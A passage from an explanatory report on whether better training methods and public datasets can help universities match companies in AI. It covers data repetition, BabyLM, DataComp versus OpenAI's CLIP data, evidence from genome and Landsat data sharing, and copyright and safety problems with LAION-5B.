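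The data here was narrow but not small, since 88 billion tokens is more than a laboratory could use with 10^21 FLOP of training compute. A dataset's contents therefore matter separately from its size, and no training method can recover a fact that appears nowhere in the data.

### Better training recipes

Within that limit, a better way of training can make up for a great deal of data. The clearest example is the vision transformer, which reads a picture as a sequence of patches. Older image models, called convolutional networks, are built to assume that neighbouring pixels belong together and that an object looks much the same wherever it is in the picture. A transformer has to learn both from examples. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), who introduced the vision transformer at Google in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, found that it did worse than comparable convolutional networks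 when both trained only on ImageNet. The version with 86 million parameters scored 77.9%. After pretraining on JFT-300M, Google's private image collection, the same network scored 84.2%, and larger ones beat the best convolutional networks. For a few months, it seemed that only the owner of such a dataset could make the new design work.

Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021), most of them at Facebook, then trained the 86-million-parameter network on ImageNet alone and reached 83.1%. Their model, DeiT, differed mainly in its training method. They cropped, recoloured and blended the pictures so that the network rarely trained on exactly the same image twice, and they switched off parts of the network at random so that it could not rely too heavily on any of them. Training took less than three days on one machine with eight GPUs, which many university groups could manage. In a further version,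 the network also learned to imitate a convolutional network that had trained on the same ImageNet pictures. After 1,000 passes through the data it scored 85.2%, a percentage point above the JFT version of the same size.

DeiT made up for the lack of private data partly with computation. A thousand passes through ImageNet process about 1.3 billion images, more than four passes through JFT-300M would. Its training also relied on people's knowledge that some changes to an image don't change what it shows, so a recoloured cat is still a cat. Text allows fewer such changes, because changing one word can change what a sentence means.

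Google also kept a lead, as its later model with nearly two billion parameters, pretrained on JFT-3B, made about a third fewer mistakes than DeiT. *Scaling Vision Transformers* shows that larger models make better use of data, so a laboratory that can afford one needs fewer images. When each model had ten labelled pictures per category to learn from, one with five million parameters had to process nearly 100 times as many images in pretraining to match one with about 300 million.

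### Reading the same text again

Language models are usually trained on most of their text only once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models on portions of C4 to measure how much repeating the text helps. The models had up to nearly nine billion parameters and made as many as 1,500 passes over their data. In one comparison, a model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than a model trained for one pass over 178 billion tokens.

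They summarised the results in a formula for effective data, the amount of new text that would have taught the model as much. If U is the number of different tokens and R the number of repeats after the first pass, then

effective data = U + 15 × U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

The constant 15 is their fitted estimate of how quickly repetition loses value. The table applies the formula to a collection of any size.

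| Passes through the text | Equivalent amount of new text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × the collection |
| 4 | 3.7 × |
| 16 | 10.5 × |
| 64 | 15.8 × |
| Unlimited | 16 × |

A group with little text could therefore get the benefit of up to 16 times as much, if it has the compute. For 100 million tokens, roughly what a filtered web collection contains in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian, the best model had 20 to 60 times the usual number of parameters, made 20 to 60 passes over the text and took about 7,000 times the usual compute. The total is still small, because the usual model for so little text has only about seven million parameters and needs some 4 × 10^15 FLOP. The best one needs about 3 × 10^19, which the typical academic's four A100s could complete in about seven hours. With ten times the text, however, the usual model also has ten times the parameters, so the compute rises 100-fold, and the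 same four GPUs would need about a month if the factor of 7,000 still held.

Newer studies find that the gains can stop earlier, and that reading a text too often makes a model worse. In the 2023 formula, extra passes never do harm. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared models that repeated their text with models of the same size that read only new text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about five passes when the model had 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten when it had 300. With one billion different tokens, the model predicted to perform best had 297 million parameters and read everything 5.6 times. A larger model or more passes would raise the loss. More GPUs therefore eventually stop helping anyone with a fixed collection of text, at least with an ordinary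 training recipe.

Researchers still disagree about how to use the compute before that point. Muennighoff and colleagues advise increasing the number of passes over the data slightly faster than the number of parameters. Chai and Xiong would increase both about equally. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) recommends larger models and fewer passes once the compute budget is high. Chai and Xiong also found that a model did much worse when it trained on one portion of the text several times before moving to the next than when the repeats were spread out. Spreading them out takes no extra compute.

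With better training settings, models can grow larger before extra size stops helping. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens of web text and set no limit on computing power. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, because it memorised the text instead of learning from it. They then raised weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorising. At about 30 times the usual weight decay, the loss kept falling as the models grew.

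They did better by training several models separately and averaging their predictions (ensembling). Together, three models of 300 million parameters beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. They estimate that an ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match all their improvements combined. That estimate assumes unlimited compute, but much of the gain needs only modest compute. Training eight models of 300 million parameters, each reading the text 16 times, takes about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, or half a day on four A100s. One more model of that size, trained to copy the eight, kept 83% of the gain from ensembling. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gain, equal to about 1.3 times the data, from also training a model to predict text while random parts of its input are hidden.

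These improvements are real, but the gap in data is much larger. Stanford HAI reports that leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens. A university that makes 200 million tokens as useful as a billion still has the equivalent of less than a ten-thousandth of that.

### Language models that read as much as a child

Children learn to speak from far less language than commercial models are trained on, so small datasets must in principle be enough for much linguistic skill. Chinchilla was trained on more than 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard, according to the website of the BabyLM challenge (BabyLM, 2026). Since 2023 the challenge has invited researchers to train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers supply a collection of children's stories, film subtitles, conversations, simple encyclopedia articles and speech addressed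 to children.

These models learn grammar well. Wilcox and other organisers (2025) reviewed the first round and concluded that a model can learn robust linguistic generalisations from a human-scale dataset, though not yet in the way a child might. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained on 100 million words in the 2025 round matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, which tests whether a model can tell which of two similar sentences is grammatical. It also reports that the same models fell short of both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of tests of understanding.

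Training on so little text seems to keep models from gaining at least one important ability. Larger models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the question, without further training. Charpentier and colleagues hoped to use this ability so that their tests would take less computing, but found that the entries could not do it reliably. They cite earlier research in which the internal mechanisms it requires appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

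The contest also shows that compute can substitute for data. In 2024 the organisers noticed that entries scored higher the more passes they made through the text, which favoured groups with more GPUs. From 2025 they limited competitors to ten passes. That year, more compute was no longer associated with higher scores in the two text-only tracks, and changes to the network or the training objective worked best. But progress was slow, and no entry in the 100-million-word track beat the organisers' own model, which used the previous year's winning design.

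Qiushi Engine, an AI research system from Zhejiang University, held first place on the public ten-million-word leaderboard on 8 September 2026. Its best model averaged 42.25 across nine measures, against 41.80 for the best entry from anyone else. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system planned and ran the experiments and analysed the results. The system's methods included restating passages more briefly, to make room for other text in the word budget, and hiding nearby clues so that the model had to use information from earlier in the passage.

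Models trained on ten million words evidently learn a fair amount of grammar but almost nothing about how objects behave. The ten leading models that Yang and colleagues list scored between 67% and 73% on grammar. On questions about everyday physical actions, they scored between 36% and 41%, while guessing would give 37.5%.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) notes that researchers still debate how far such benchmarks measure real knowledge of syntax and disagree about what a realistic collection of children's language would contain. The 2026 rules allow entrants to use feedback from a teacher model. A model whose teacher was trained on trillions of words is no longer learning from ten million words alone, even if it stays within the word limit.

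### Choosing examples from a large pool

If most new examples repeat old ones, a researcher might do better by choosing examples carefully than by collecting more. *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) showed mathematically that with a good enough way of ranking examples, error could fall exponentially as the chosen set grows, instead of following the slow curve of a scaling law. In its experiments on ImageNet and two smaller image collections, error also fell faster than usual, though not as fast as the theory allows.

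Which examples are best to keep depends on how much data there is. When data is plentiful, it is better to keep the hard examples, because the easy ones repeat each other, but when data is scarce, it is better to keep the easy ones, since a model that has not learned the typical cat gains little from a strange one. This makes the method less useful to universities, because it helps most when the dataset is already large. Ranking the examples also takes computation, and most of the best rankings that Sorscher and colleagues tested required a label for every image. They designed another that grouped similar images without labels, but it relied on a pretrained model.

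Muennighoff and colleagues found that filtering training text helped mainly when the collection was noisy. Adding different material can be more useful, and mixing in computer code had the effect of doubling the data, even on tests that contained only ordinary language.

Better selection has nevertheless improved public collections a great deal. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, for example, compares Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a fully open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, with xAI's Grok 4. The Olmo model has about 32 billion parameters, while the report gives three trillion for Grok 4. According to the report, the Olmo model achieves comparable results on several tests "through pruning, deduplication, and curation alone".

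The report's own chart does not support this. It plots only one test, AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems for American high-school students. Grok 4 scored 92.7% and the Olmo model, labeled "Olmo 3" in the chart, scored 78.1%, so the Olmo model got three times as many problems wrong. The Allen Institute had also trained it by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, so careful data selection was not the only reason for its score.

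The Allen Institute pretrained Olmo on nearly six trillion tokens, about four times as many as were used for Chinchilla, so Olmo isn't an example of small data either. A model can have few parameters and still be trained on a lot of data. The result is still encouraging for open research, because it shows that a non-profit that publishes all its data and code can come close to a company's leading model on a hard test, although this took trillions of tokens and a large computer.

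### Data written by other models

Researchers who run out of real examples can use a model to generate synthetic ones. According to Stanford HAI, earlier studies of pretraining found that models can deteriorate when synthetic text replaces real text, but later ones found that models avoid this if some real text is kept. Mixing the two can make training five to ten times as fast, which would help laboratories that are short of GPUs, but the final model is no better than one trained on real data. Training only on synthetic text has worked for small models and narrow tasks, such as classification or writing code, but not for large general-purpose models.

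Synthetic examples are more useful after pretraining, when a model is learning to follow instructions or reason through problems. In the well-known *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), a group led from Stanford and the University of Washington collected about 59,000 questions, chose 1,000 that were varied and difficult, and recorded how one of Google's Gemini models reasoned through each of them. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. When the finished model was about to stop reasoning early, the group added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

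The result, s1-32B, solved 17 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, compared with eight for the Qwen model it started from. Without the "Wait" method, the model solved 15 problems after training on 1,000 carefully chosen examples and 11 after training on 1,000 random ones. Training on all 59,000 examples raised that to only 16, although it took more than 50 times as many GPU-hours. With 30 problems, a difference of one or two means little, but the gain over the original Qwen model is large.

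The thousand examples cannot have taught s1 all its mathematics. Alibaba had pretrained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. For a model of this size, that took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D. The 26 minutes of fine-tuning took at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, about 140,000 times less. The examples seem mostly to have taught the model to use what it already knew by reasoning for longer. Its knowledge came from Alibaba's pretraining and its way of reasoning from a Google model, and the Stanford group did not pay to train either company's model.

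Training a model on another model's answers is a form of distillation, and it brings in outside data only if the other model was trained on such data. DeiT learned from a network trained only on ImageNet, and Kim and colleagues' final model learned from eight others trained on the same 200 million tokens, so neither used outside data. A university that distils a commercial model benefits from a private dataset without seeing it, but only while the company allows it. The company can hide its model's reasoning, and the terms of use for some commercial models forbid customers from using the answers to train competing models.

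### Ideas that larger laboratories adopt

Small-data research may contribute to leading models even if it cannot produce them. The BabyLM organisers describe small-scale pretraining as a "sandbox" for techniques that could later work at larger scale. Barnett's survey showed that many methods in today's large models began in small experiments. Such experiments take little computing power, so a group can try many ideas. One example is BPE-dropout, which randomly varies how words are split into tokens so that a model does not see a repeated sentence in the same form each time. Researchers introduced it for machine translation, and Chai and Xiong note that the developers of ERNIE, Baidu's family of large models, now use it in large-scale pretraining.

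Large laboratories also have a growing reason to look for such ideas. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold each year, while the amount of web text grows by only 3%. Epoch AI has projected that developers could exhaust the supply of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Companies would then have too little text for their computers, the same problem that BabyLM sets on purpose, and academic work on rereading and regularisation would apply directly to them.

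It is less certain that a method that works on a small dataset will work on a large one. Kim and colleagues predict that their gains will persist with more text, but they are extrapolating from small collections. Chai and Xiong, whose main set of models had at most 361 million parameters, found that the best number of passes through the same text fell from about 15 to four as models grew from 127 million to two billion parameters. A university that tested only the smallest model would have recommended nearly four times too many passes for the largest. Even research on small datasets can need a large computer. Muennighoff and colleagues tested a model with nearly nine billion parameters, and one such run takes about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, or three months on four A100s.

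A method that does carry over to larger data helps companies too. Universities stand to gain most in small languages, where a company may have no more text than anyone else. If only 100 million tokens of Basque exist on the web, a university with a better training method could train a better Basque model from scratch than Google could. Google's remaining advantage would be a large model pretrained on other languages, some of whose knowledge carries over to Basque.

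## The case for releasing large datasets to the public

Better training methods get more out of a small dataset, but they cannot supply facts that it leaves out. That gives some support to the proposal that large datasets should be public. The proposal also depends on four further claims:

1. Many people can use the same data without using it up.
2. Open access leads to more research, and to more varied research.
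3. Public datasets can be as good as private ones.
4. Academics can afford to train on them.

Economists have tested the first two, mostly outside AI. The evidence for the other two comes from attempts to rebuild what companies keep private.

### Sharing data and paying for it

If one person eats a kilogram of rice, nobody else can. Economists call such goods rival. Data is nonrival, because any number of people can train models on the same million labelled images at once. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, built a simple model of an economy in which firms learn from data, such as recordings of car journeys. Each firm's output depends on its labour and on its data, and η measures how much the data matters. A firm can learn from its own customers' data and, if the others share, from theirs. If N similar firms go from sharing nothing to sharing everything,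 each firm's output rises by a factor of

[(α + (1 − α) × N) / α]^(η / (1 − η))

where α is the weight of the firm's own data. For illustration, take 100 firms, α = 0.5 and η = 0.05. Sharing then raises output by about 27% with no extra labour. If η is 0.1, the gain is about 67%.

Firms may still hoard their data, because a rival could use it to build a better product and take their customers. Jones and Tonetti find that this can do society great harm. They recommend giving people ownership of the data about themselves, rather than publishing everything, so that each person could sell it to many buyers and keep some of it private. In their numerical examples, this arrangement comes close to the best possible outcome. Universities could then get data that companies now hold, but would have to pay for it.

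Copying a dataset costs almost nothing, but making one can be expensive, and a company that had to publish whatever it collected would have less reason to collect it. Governments avoid this problem when they pay for the data themselves, as they have for the Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures, and ERA5, a record of past weather.

### Genes and satellite images

Two groups sequenced the human genome under different rules, which makes it possible to see how restrictions on data affect later research. The Human Genome Project, a public effort that began in 1990, came to post its sequences online within 24 hours. The company Celera sequenced the genome between 1999 and 2001 and restricted the use of genes that the public project had not yet reached. Academics could use Celera's data for free in non-commercial research, but drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for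 access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on a gene had to negotiate a licence. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it too, and all of them had ended by 2003.

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared the 1,682 genes that Celera had held with other genes sequenced in 2001. By 2009, the Celera genes had an average of 1.2 papers linking them to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for the others. About 3% of the Celera genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. These differences overstate the effect of the restrictions because the public project had sequenced some genes of known medical value first.

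Williams therefore also compared Celera's genes with each other. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and the number of earlier papers about a gene did not predict the year in which it was sequenced. The two groups soon attracted similar numbers of new papers each year, but knowledge about the genes released later stayed roughly a year behind. Across all the tests, Williams estimates that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20–30%.

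Celera may still have done more good than harm. After the company announced its plans, the public project brought its completion date forward from 2005 to 2003, so the competition may have made all the later research possible sooner. Williams argues only that, once Celera had sequenced the genes, a public body might have done better to pay the company a lump sum and release the data.

Satellite images provide a second test. The US Landsat programme has photographed the Earth's surface since 1972. In 1985 the government handed it to a private operator, which charged $4,400 per image and did not let buyers share them. In 1995 the government took the programme back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free.

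*Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) examines about 24,000 papers that used Landsat satellite images. To separate the effect of access from the general growth of environmental science, the study divides the Earth into blocks of about 115 by 115 miles. Clouds and technical faults had left some blocks with many good images and others with few, and cheaper access should matter most where more images were available. After access became cheaper in 1995, the number of papers per block rose about threefold in the well-covered blocks relative to the rest, and the number of highly cited papers rose about sixfold. The sixfold figure is less reliable because there was only about one highly cited paper a year for every 500 blocks.

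Most of the growth came from scientists with fewer resources, at universities ranked between 50th and 200th in the world and in countries outside the high-income group. After 1995, papers by newcomers to Landsat covered 3,982 places that no earlier Landsat paper had studied, while papers by established users added 1,965. Newcomers also studied new subjects, such as a disease that freshwater snails spread in China. Nagaraj and colleagues present these findings as descriptions of what happened after 1995, and do not back them with the comparison between blocks that supports their main result.

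Landsat satellite images were still expensive in 1995. The government put them online for free in 2008, and *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy* describes a large rise in downloads and a rapid spread of scientific uses.

Celera restricted its gene data much less than Google restricts its image collection JFT-300M, which outsiders cannot use. If mild restrictions cut research by a fifth or more, strict ones might cut it further. But the effect also depends on whether researchers can find a substitute. They can't replace a missing gene with a different one, but they can use many different sets of pictures to teach a model what a cat looks like. Training a large model also takes far more computing power than reading a gene sequence or comparing a few satellite images.

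### How public image data overtook OpenAI's

The best evidence on whether public data can match private data comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. It learns from images paired with the text that accompanies them on the web. At each training step, one network turns a batch of N images into lists of numbers, and a second network does the same for their captions. Only N of the N × N possible image-caption combinations are real pairs. Training adjusts both networks so that the lists for real pairs become more similar and those for the other combinations less similar. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, which gives about a billion combinations per step.

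A trained CLIP model can sort pictures into categories without labelled examples. A researcher writes a short caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the caption that best matches each picture.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* that existing public datasets were too small. YFCC-100M, a collection of 100 million Flickr photos, shrank to 15 million when the researchers kept only photos with proper English titles or descriptions. They therefore collected 400 million image-text pairs from public web sources, searching for text that contained one of 500,000 words or phrases and taking up to 20,000 pairs for each. OpenAI released the model's code and parameters but not the dataset, so outsiders did not know which public images it had chosen.

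LAION, a non-profit research organisation, set out to build a public equivalent. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted images with their alt-text, the description a browser can show when a picture does not load. They used one of OpenAI's released CLIP models to score how well each text matched its picture, and discarded the poor matches. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English.

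*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) later compared several datasets by the accuracy of the CLIP models trained on them. The models below all have the same design and amount of training. Accuracy is measured on ImageNet, without training on its labels.

| Training data | Pairs | Public? | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's collection | 400 million | No | 75.5% |
| LAION-400M | 400 million | Yes | 72.8% |
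| LAION-2B (English part of LAION-5B) | 2.3 billion | Yes | 73.1% |
| DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion | Yes | 79.2% |

LAION's data was slightly worse than OpenAI's at first, and more of it barely helped until the models also trained for longer. With about 2.6 times as much training, a model trained on LAION-2B reached 75.2% accuracy on ImageNet. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) investigated this in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, training models of several sizes on LAION's data with up to 1,520 A100 GPUs. ImageNet error fell as compute rose, with an exponent of 0.11 for LAION's data and 0.16 for OpenAI's. Halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times the compute, where b is the exponent, so it would take about 550 times the compute with LAION's data and about 76 times with OpenAI's.

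LAION's data scaled better than OpenAI's at finding the picture that matches a caption, with exponents of 0.08 against 0.05 on one test and 0.19 against 0.10 on another. Cherti and colleagues suspect that the training data explains both results, since the model designs were identical and the training methods nearly so. The exponents for OpenAI's data are rough because the company had released only a few comparable models. Still, a public collection almost six times as large as OpenAI's gave no advantage at classification, so OpenAI must have chosen its image-caption pairs well for that task.

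Gadre and colleagues created DataComp, a contest to improve the choice of image-text pairs. Unlike most machine-learning contests, it fixes the model and training code and lets entrants change the data. They can select from a pool of 12.8 billion pairs from Common Crawl or bring their own. Training on the whole pool gave 72.3% accuracy on ImageNet. The best selection kept only 1.4 billion pairs and reached 79.2% with the same amount of training. Even a subset of 400 million pairs, the size of OpenAI's collection, beat OpenAI's model.

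This selection kept pairs that scored in the top 30% for the match between picture and text, according to one of OpenAI's CLIP models, and whose pictures resembled ImageNet's training images. The second rule favours a model that will be tested on ImageNet, but the average score across 38 tests still rose from 62.1 for the unfiltered pool to 66.3. The dependence on OpenAI is a greater concern, because the public dataset outperformed the private one partly because it was filtered with a model that OpenAI had trained on the private one.

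The new models also did worse than OpenAI's at helping language models answer questions about pictures. Developers often connect CLIP's image network to a language model for this purpose. In *OpenVision*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared image networks used this way. On a test of reading text in pictures, OpenAI's network scored 177, one trained on LAION-2B scored 165 and one trained on DataComp-1B scored 131. The group, at the University of California, Santa Cruz, then trained its own network on the DataComp pairs with additional captions written by a model that used Meta's Llama 3. This network scored 315 and also beat OpenAI's on most of the other tests.

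Public data overtook OpenAI's 2021 collection in about two years for classification and about four for answering questions about pictures. Meanwhile, companies developed newer models, such as Google's SigLIP 2, which was also trained on private data. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (October 2026) ranks SigLIP 2 in the first six places and OpenAI's CLIP no higher than 25th.

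### Public text and fully open language models

Public text collections are now about as large as the ones companies use. In 2024, Hugging Face released FineWeb, which contains 15 trillion tokens of filtered web text. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang et al., 2024) extended the DataComp contest to language models, with a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on the best selection from that pool scored 64% on the MMLU exam questions, close to the score of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took more than six times as much compute to train.

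Both collections contain copyrighted pages, but the Common Pile consists only of public-domain and openly licensed text. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, gathered eight terabytes of it and trained two models with seven billion parameters, which performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 model of the same size. Llama 2 was two years old by then, so avoiding unlicensed text still limited performance, but less than many developers had assumed.

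Developers of fully open models now compare them directly with open-weight models. Apertus is a project of Switzerland's two federal technology universities and its national supercomputing centre. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), its eight-billion-parameter model followed instructions better than every other model of similar size in the comparison, including Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-9B. It also led on AGIEval, a set of exam questions, but the Allen Institute's fully open Olmo 3 was better at mathematics and code.

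The chip company AMD has made similar progress with a mixture-of-experts model that uses 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives average scores for the model that match or beat those of open-weight and fully open models with similar numbers of active parameters.

In both reports, developers measured their own models on tests they had chosen, so small leads mean little. Even so, the reports together make it likely that public data is no longer the main obstacle to building a good small model. This may not hold for larger models. The Allen Institute's 32-billion-parameter Olmo model trailed Grok 4, but Grok 4 is so much larger that data alone cannot explain the gap.

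Fully open models also remain rare among the strongest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that most publicly released models come without their training code or data. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found open training data for two of the 50 best models on a coding test, both versions of StarCoder2.

### What academics can afford to train

Gadre and colleagues offered their contest at four sizes so that groups with little hardware could take part. They report that a training run took four hours on one A100 at the smallest size and 81 hours on 512 A100s at the largest. The table shows these times converted to the four A100s a typical academic has, along with times for the two middle sizes, estimated from the amount of computation each needs.

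| Contest size | Pairs in the pool | Time on four A100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 12.8 million | 1 hour |
| Medium | 128 million | 10 hours |
| Large | 1.28 billion | 11 days |
| Extra large | 12.8 billion | 14 months |

A small group can test many ways of choosing data, but it cannot train the model that beat OpenAI's. Small tests are useful because the selection methods ranked mostly the same at different sizes. But the method that won at the largest size came fourth of the seven main methods at the smallest, so a group with only a few GPU-hours would have chosen a different one.

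Language models show the same pattern. Training the *DataComp-LM* model took about 10^23 FLOP, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. That is about three years of work for four A100s, but Harvard's Kempner cluster could do it in less than two days if nobody else were using it. *Puro-2B* (2026) presents its model as a poor laboratory's answer to Qwen2-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba released in 2024. Training the *Puro-2B* model on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, cost less than $5,090.

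Public data is useful to academics at every budget, but the largest public datasets are too big for most of them to train on in full. LAION's researchers used JUWELS Booster, a public supercomputer in Germany, and received computing time from the company Stability AI. A university without access to such a machine can inspect all of a public dataset but train on only a small part of it.

### Companies use public data too

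Public data also helps the companies that universities are trying to keep up with. Google trained its image generator Imagen on LAION-400M and its own private images, and did not release the model. One could object that a public dataset helps both equally and so does not narrow the gap.

Extra data brings smaller and smaller gains, so the scaling law suggests that a large public dataset would nearly cancel a company's lead in data if both sides could use all of it. Suppose a university has one unit of data, a company has ten, and the reducible error falls with an exponent of 0.3. The university's error is then 10^0.3, or about two, times the company's. If somebody publishes another 100 units of the same kind of data, the university has 101 and the company 110, and the university's error is only about 3% higher.

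That result holds only if the university can afford to train on 101 units and the private data is the same kind as the public data. These conditions are often not met. A company with millions of chatbot conversations can use them to predict what users will ask, but more web text does not help a university do the same. Public data removes a company's advantage in web pages and pictures, but not its advantage in user records.

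Companies also make much of the public data, which makes it a poor measure of academic independence. Hugging Face built FineWeb, and staff at Apple and the Toyota Research Institute worked on *DataComp-LM*. LAION depended on OpenAI's model to filter its pairs, and the Santa Cruz group depended on Meta's to write captions. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that four of the five models most often used to generate synthetic text datasets came from OpenAI, whose terms restrict using its models' output to build competitors.

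For a researcher, though, it may not matter who paid for a dataset. A university can go on using FineWeb even if Hugging Face never releases another dataset. But a company can stop releasing data when its business changes, and a dataset of web text or user questions loses value as it ages.

### Copyright, consent and safety

Most large public datasets come from the web, where few people gave permission for this use. Longpre and colleagues examined 3,916 public datasets of text, speech and video from 1990 to 2024, and traced each to its original sources. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the material in widely used ones came from sources that forbid commercial use or set similar limits. People who download a dataset usually see only its own licence, not the terms set by its sources.

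Such limits restrict companies more than universities, because most academic research is non-commercial. They become a problem when a university releases a model that anyone can use, including companies. In 2024 a court in Hamburg dismissed a photographer's claim against LAION over a picture in its dataset, relying on a German exception that allows copying for scientific text and data mining. The exception protects a research organisation that compiles a dataset, but may not protect a business that trains a product on it. Courts in other countries apply different rules, so a dataset that is lawful to use in one country can be legally risky in another.

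Website owners have also begun to block the programs that collect pages for AI. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), an earlier study by many of the same researchers as the audit, found that about 5% of the text in the public collection C4 had become off-limits to AI crawlers within a year. For the most actively maintained sources, the figure was more than a quarter. Owners have good reasons to refuse, but the change gives companies that copied the pages earlier or can pay for a licence an advantage over universities that start collecting now.

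The most serious problem with LAION-5B was its content. Schuhmann and colleagues labelled offensive images instead of removing them, so that researchers could study them, and advised against using the dataset in commercial products. They used CLIP to screen out illegal images, but in December 2023 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset still included more than a thousand links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION took the dataset offline. In August 2024 it published a new version, Re-LAION-5B, after working with child-protection organisations to remove 2,236 links.

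Critics of open data can point out that eight months passed between the two versions, and that LAION could not recall the copies people had downloaded or the models they had trained. The withdrawal also made research harder to repeat, since scientists who had not kept a copy could no longer run Cherti and colleagues' experiments on the original data.

Defenders can reply that outsiders found the images only because they could search the dataset. Nobody outside OpenAI could run the same check on the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP, which also came from the open web. This is a strong argument for letting outsiders inspect datasets, but it does not show that unrestricted downloads were necessary, because Stanford's researchers would have found the same links if LAION had let only approved institutions search the collection.

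Careful preparation has lowered the risk in later datasets. Gadre and colleagues removed about 19% of their downloaded pairs as unsafe and blurred every face they detected. They found that the blurring hardly affected the models' accuracy. The Common Pile avoids most copyright disputes by using only openly licensed text. Neither approach helps much with data such as private conversations or medical records, where the sensitive content is also what makes the data useful.

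### If every private dataset became public tomorrow

Leaving aside the harm to privacy, universities would gain least in building frontier models if every company published all its training data. Computing power is what they lack most for that, and a small laboratory already has more public web text than it can train on. Companies and state-funded laboratories that own large computers but lack one of the leaders' datasets would gain most. For example, a chatbot start-up could train on OpenAI's user conversations, and a national health service could compare its records with Epic's.

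University researchers who invent methods would gain more. They could repeat Google's experiments on JFT-300M, often with only a sample of the data. They could also study how companies select their data, which may help them more than the amount of data. In DataComp, better selection raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points with no extra training, and a laboratory that can train on only 58 billion tokens would benefit from choosing them well.

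Releasing large datasets would help researchers most by letting them check companies' claims. Searching a dataset for test questions, copyrighted books or illegal images takes much less computing power than training on it. Public datasets would also allow more research like *Model See, Model Do?*, which examined whether code models prefer a faulty piece of code or its repaired version, and whether the answer depends on how often each appeared in the training data. The study could include only models with searchable training data, which ruled out nearly all of the best ones.

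Publishing the data would still leave parts of commercial systems hidden. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes a closed model as a system that may alter the user's text, pass it through one or more language models and then edit the answer, without showing any of these steps. A researcher with every training document would still not know which step produced a particular answer. Repeating the training to check a company's account would require the company's computing power as well as its data.

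Releasing large datasets would at first change little for scientists who use AI models as tools. A biologist who uses a model to label cells needs it to work well, and seldom looks at its training data. Better fully open models might follow within a year or so, but open-weight models are already only months behind the best models.

The effect could be much greater for scientists who want to study the data itself. With an ordinary computer, an epidemiologist could look for a drug's side effects in Epic's records, and an economist could test theories of shopping on Amazon's sales. Cheaper Landsat images brought in scientists from poorer countries and less famous universities, who studied places and subjects that established users had neglected. This suggests that such scientists would benefit most from new public datasets. Because their research would not need GPUs, the gains would reach many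 more universities than an improvement in AI training data.

The case for keeping data private is strongest for medical records. Removing names from a medical history often does not make it anonymous, because a few dates and diagnoses can identify one person. Supervised access, which MIMIC-IV and Cosmos already offer to some researchers, suits these records better than public release. Extending that access to every university would provide much of the same scientific benefit.

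If companies expected to publish their data every year, they would probably collect less and spend less on cleaning it, and some would move their effort into whatever the rule did not cover. A single release of existing data would not have this effect, which makes Williams' suggestion of buying a company's data and publishing it attractive. A government that bought an existing collection of labelled images or licensed text would reward the company for making it, and every university could then use it.

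## Three fields compared: protein structure, weather and mathematics

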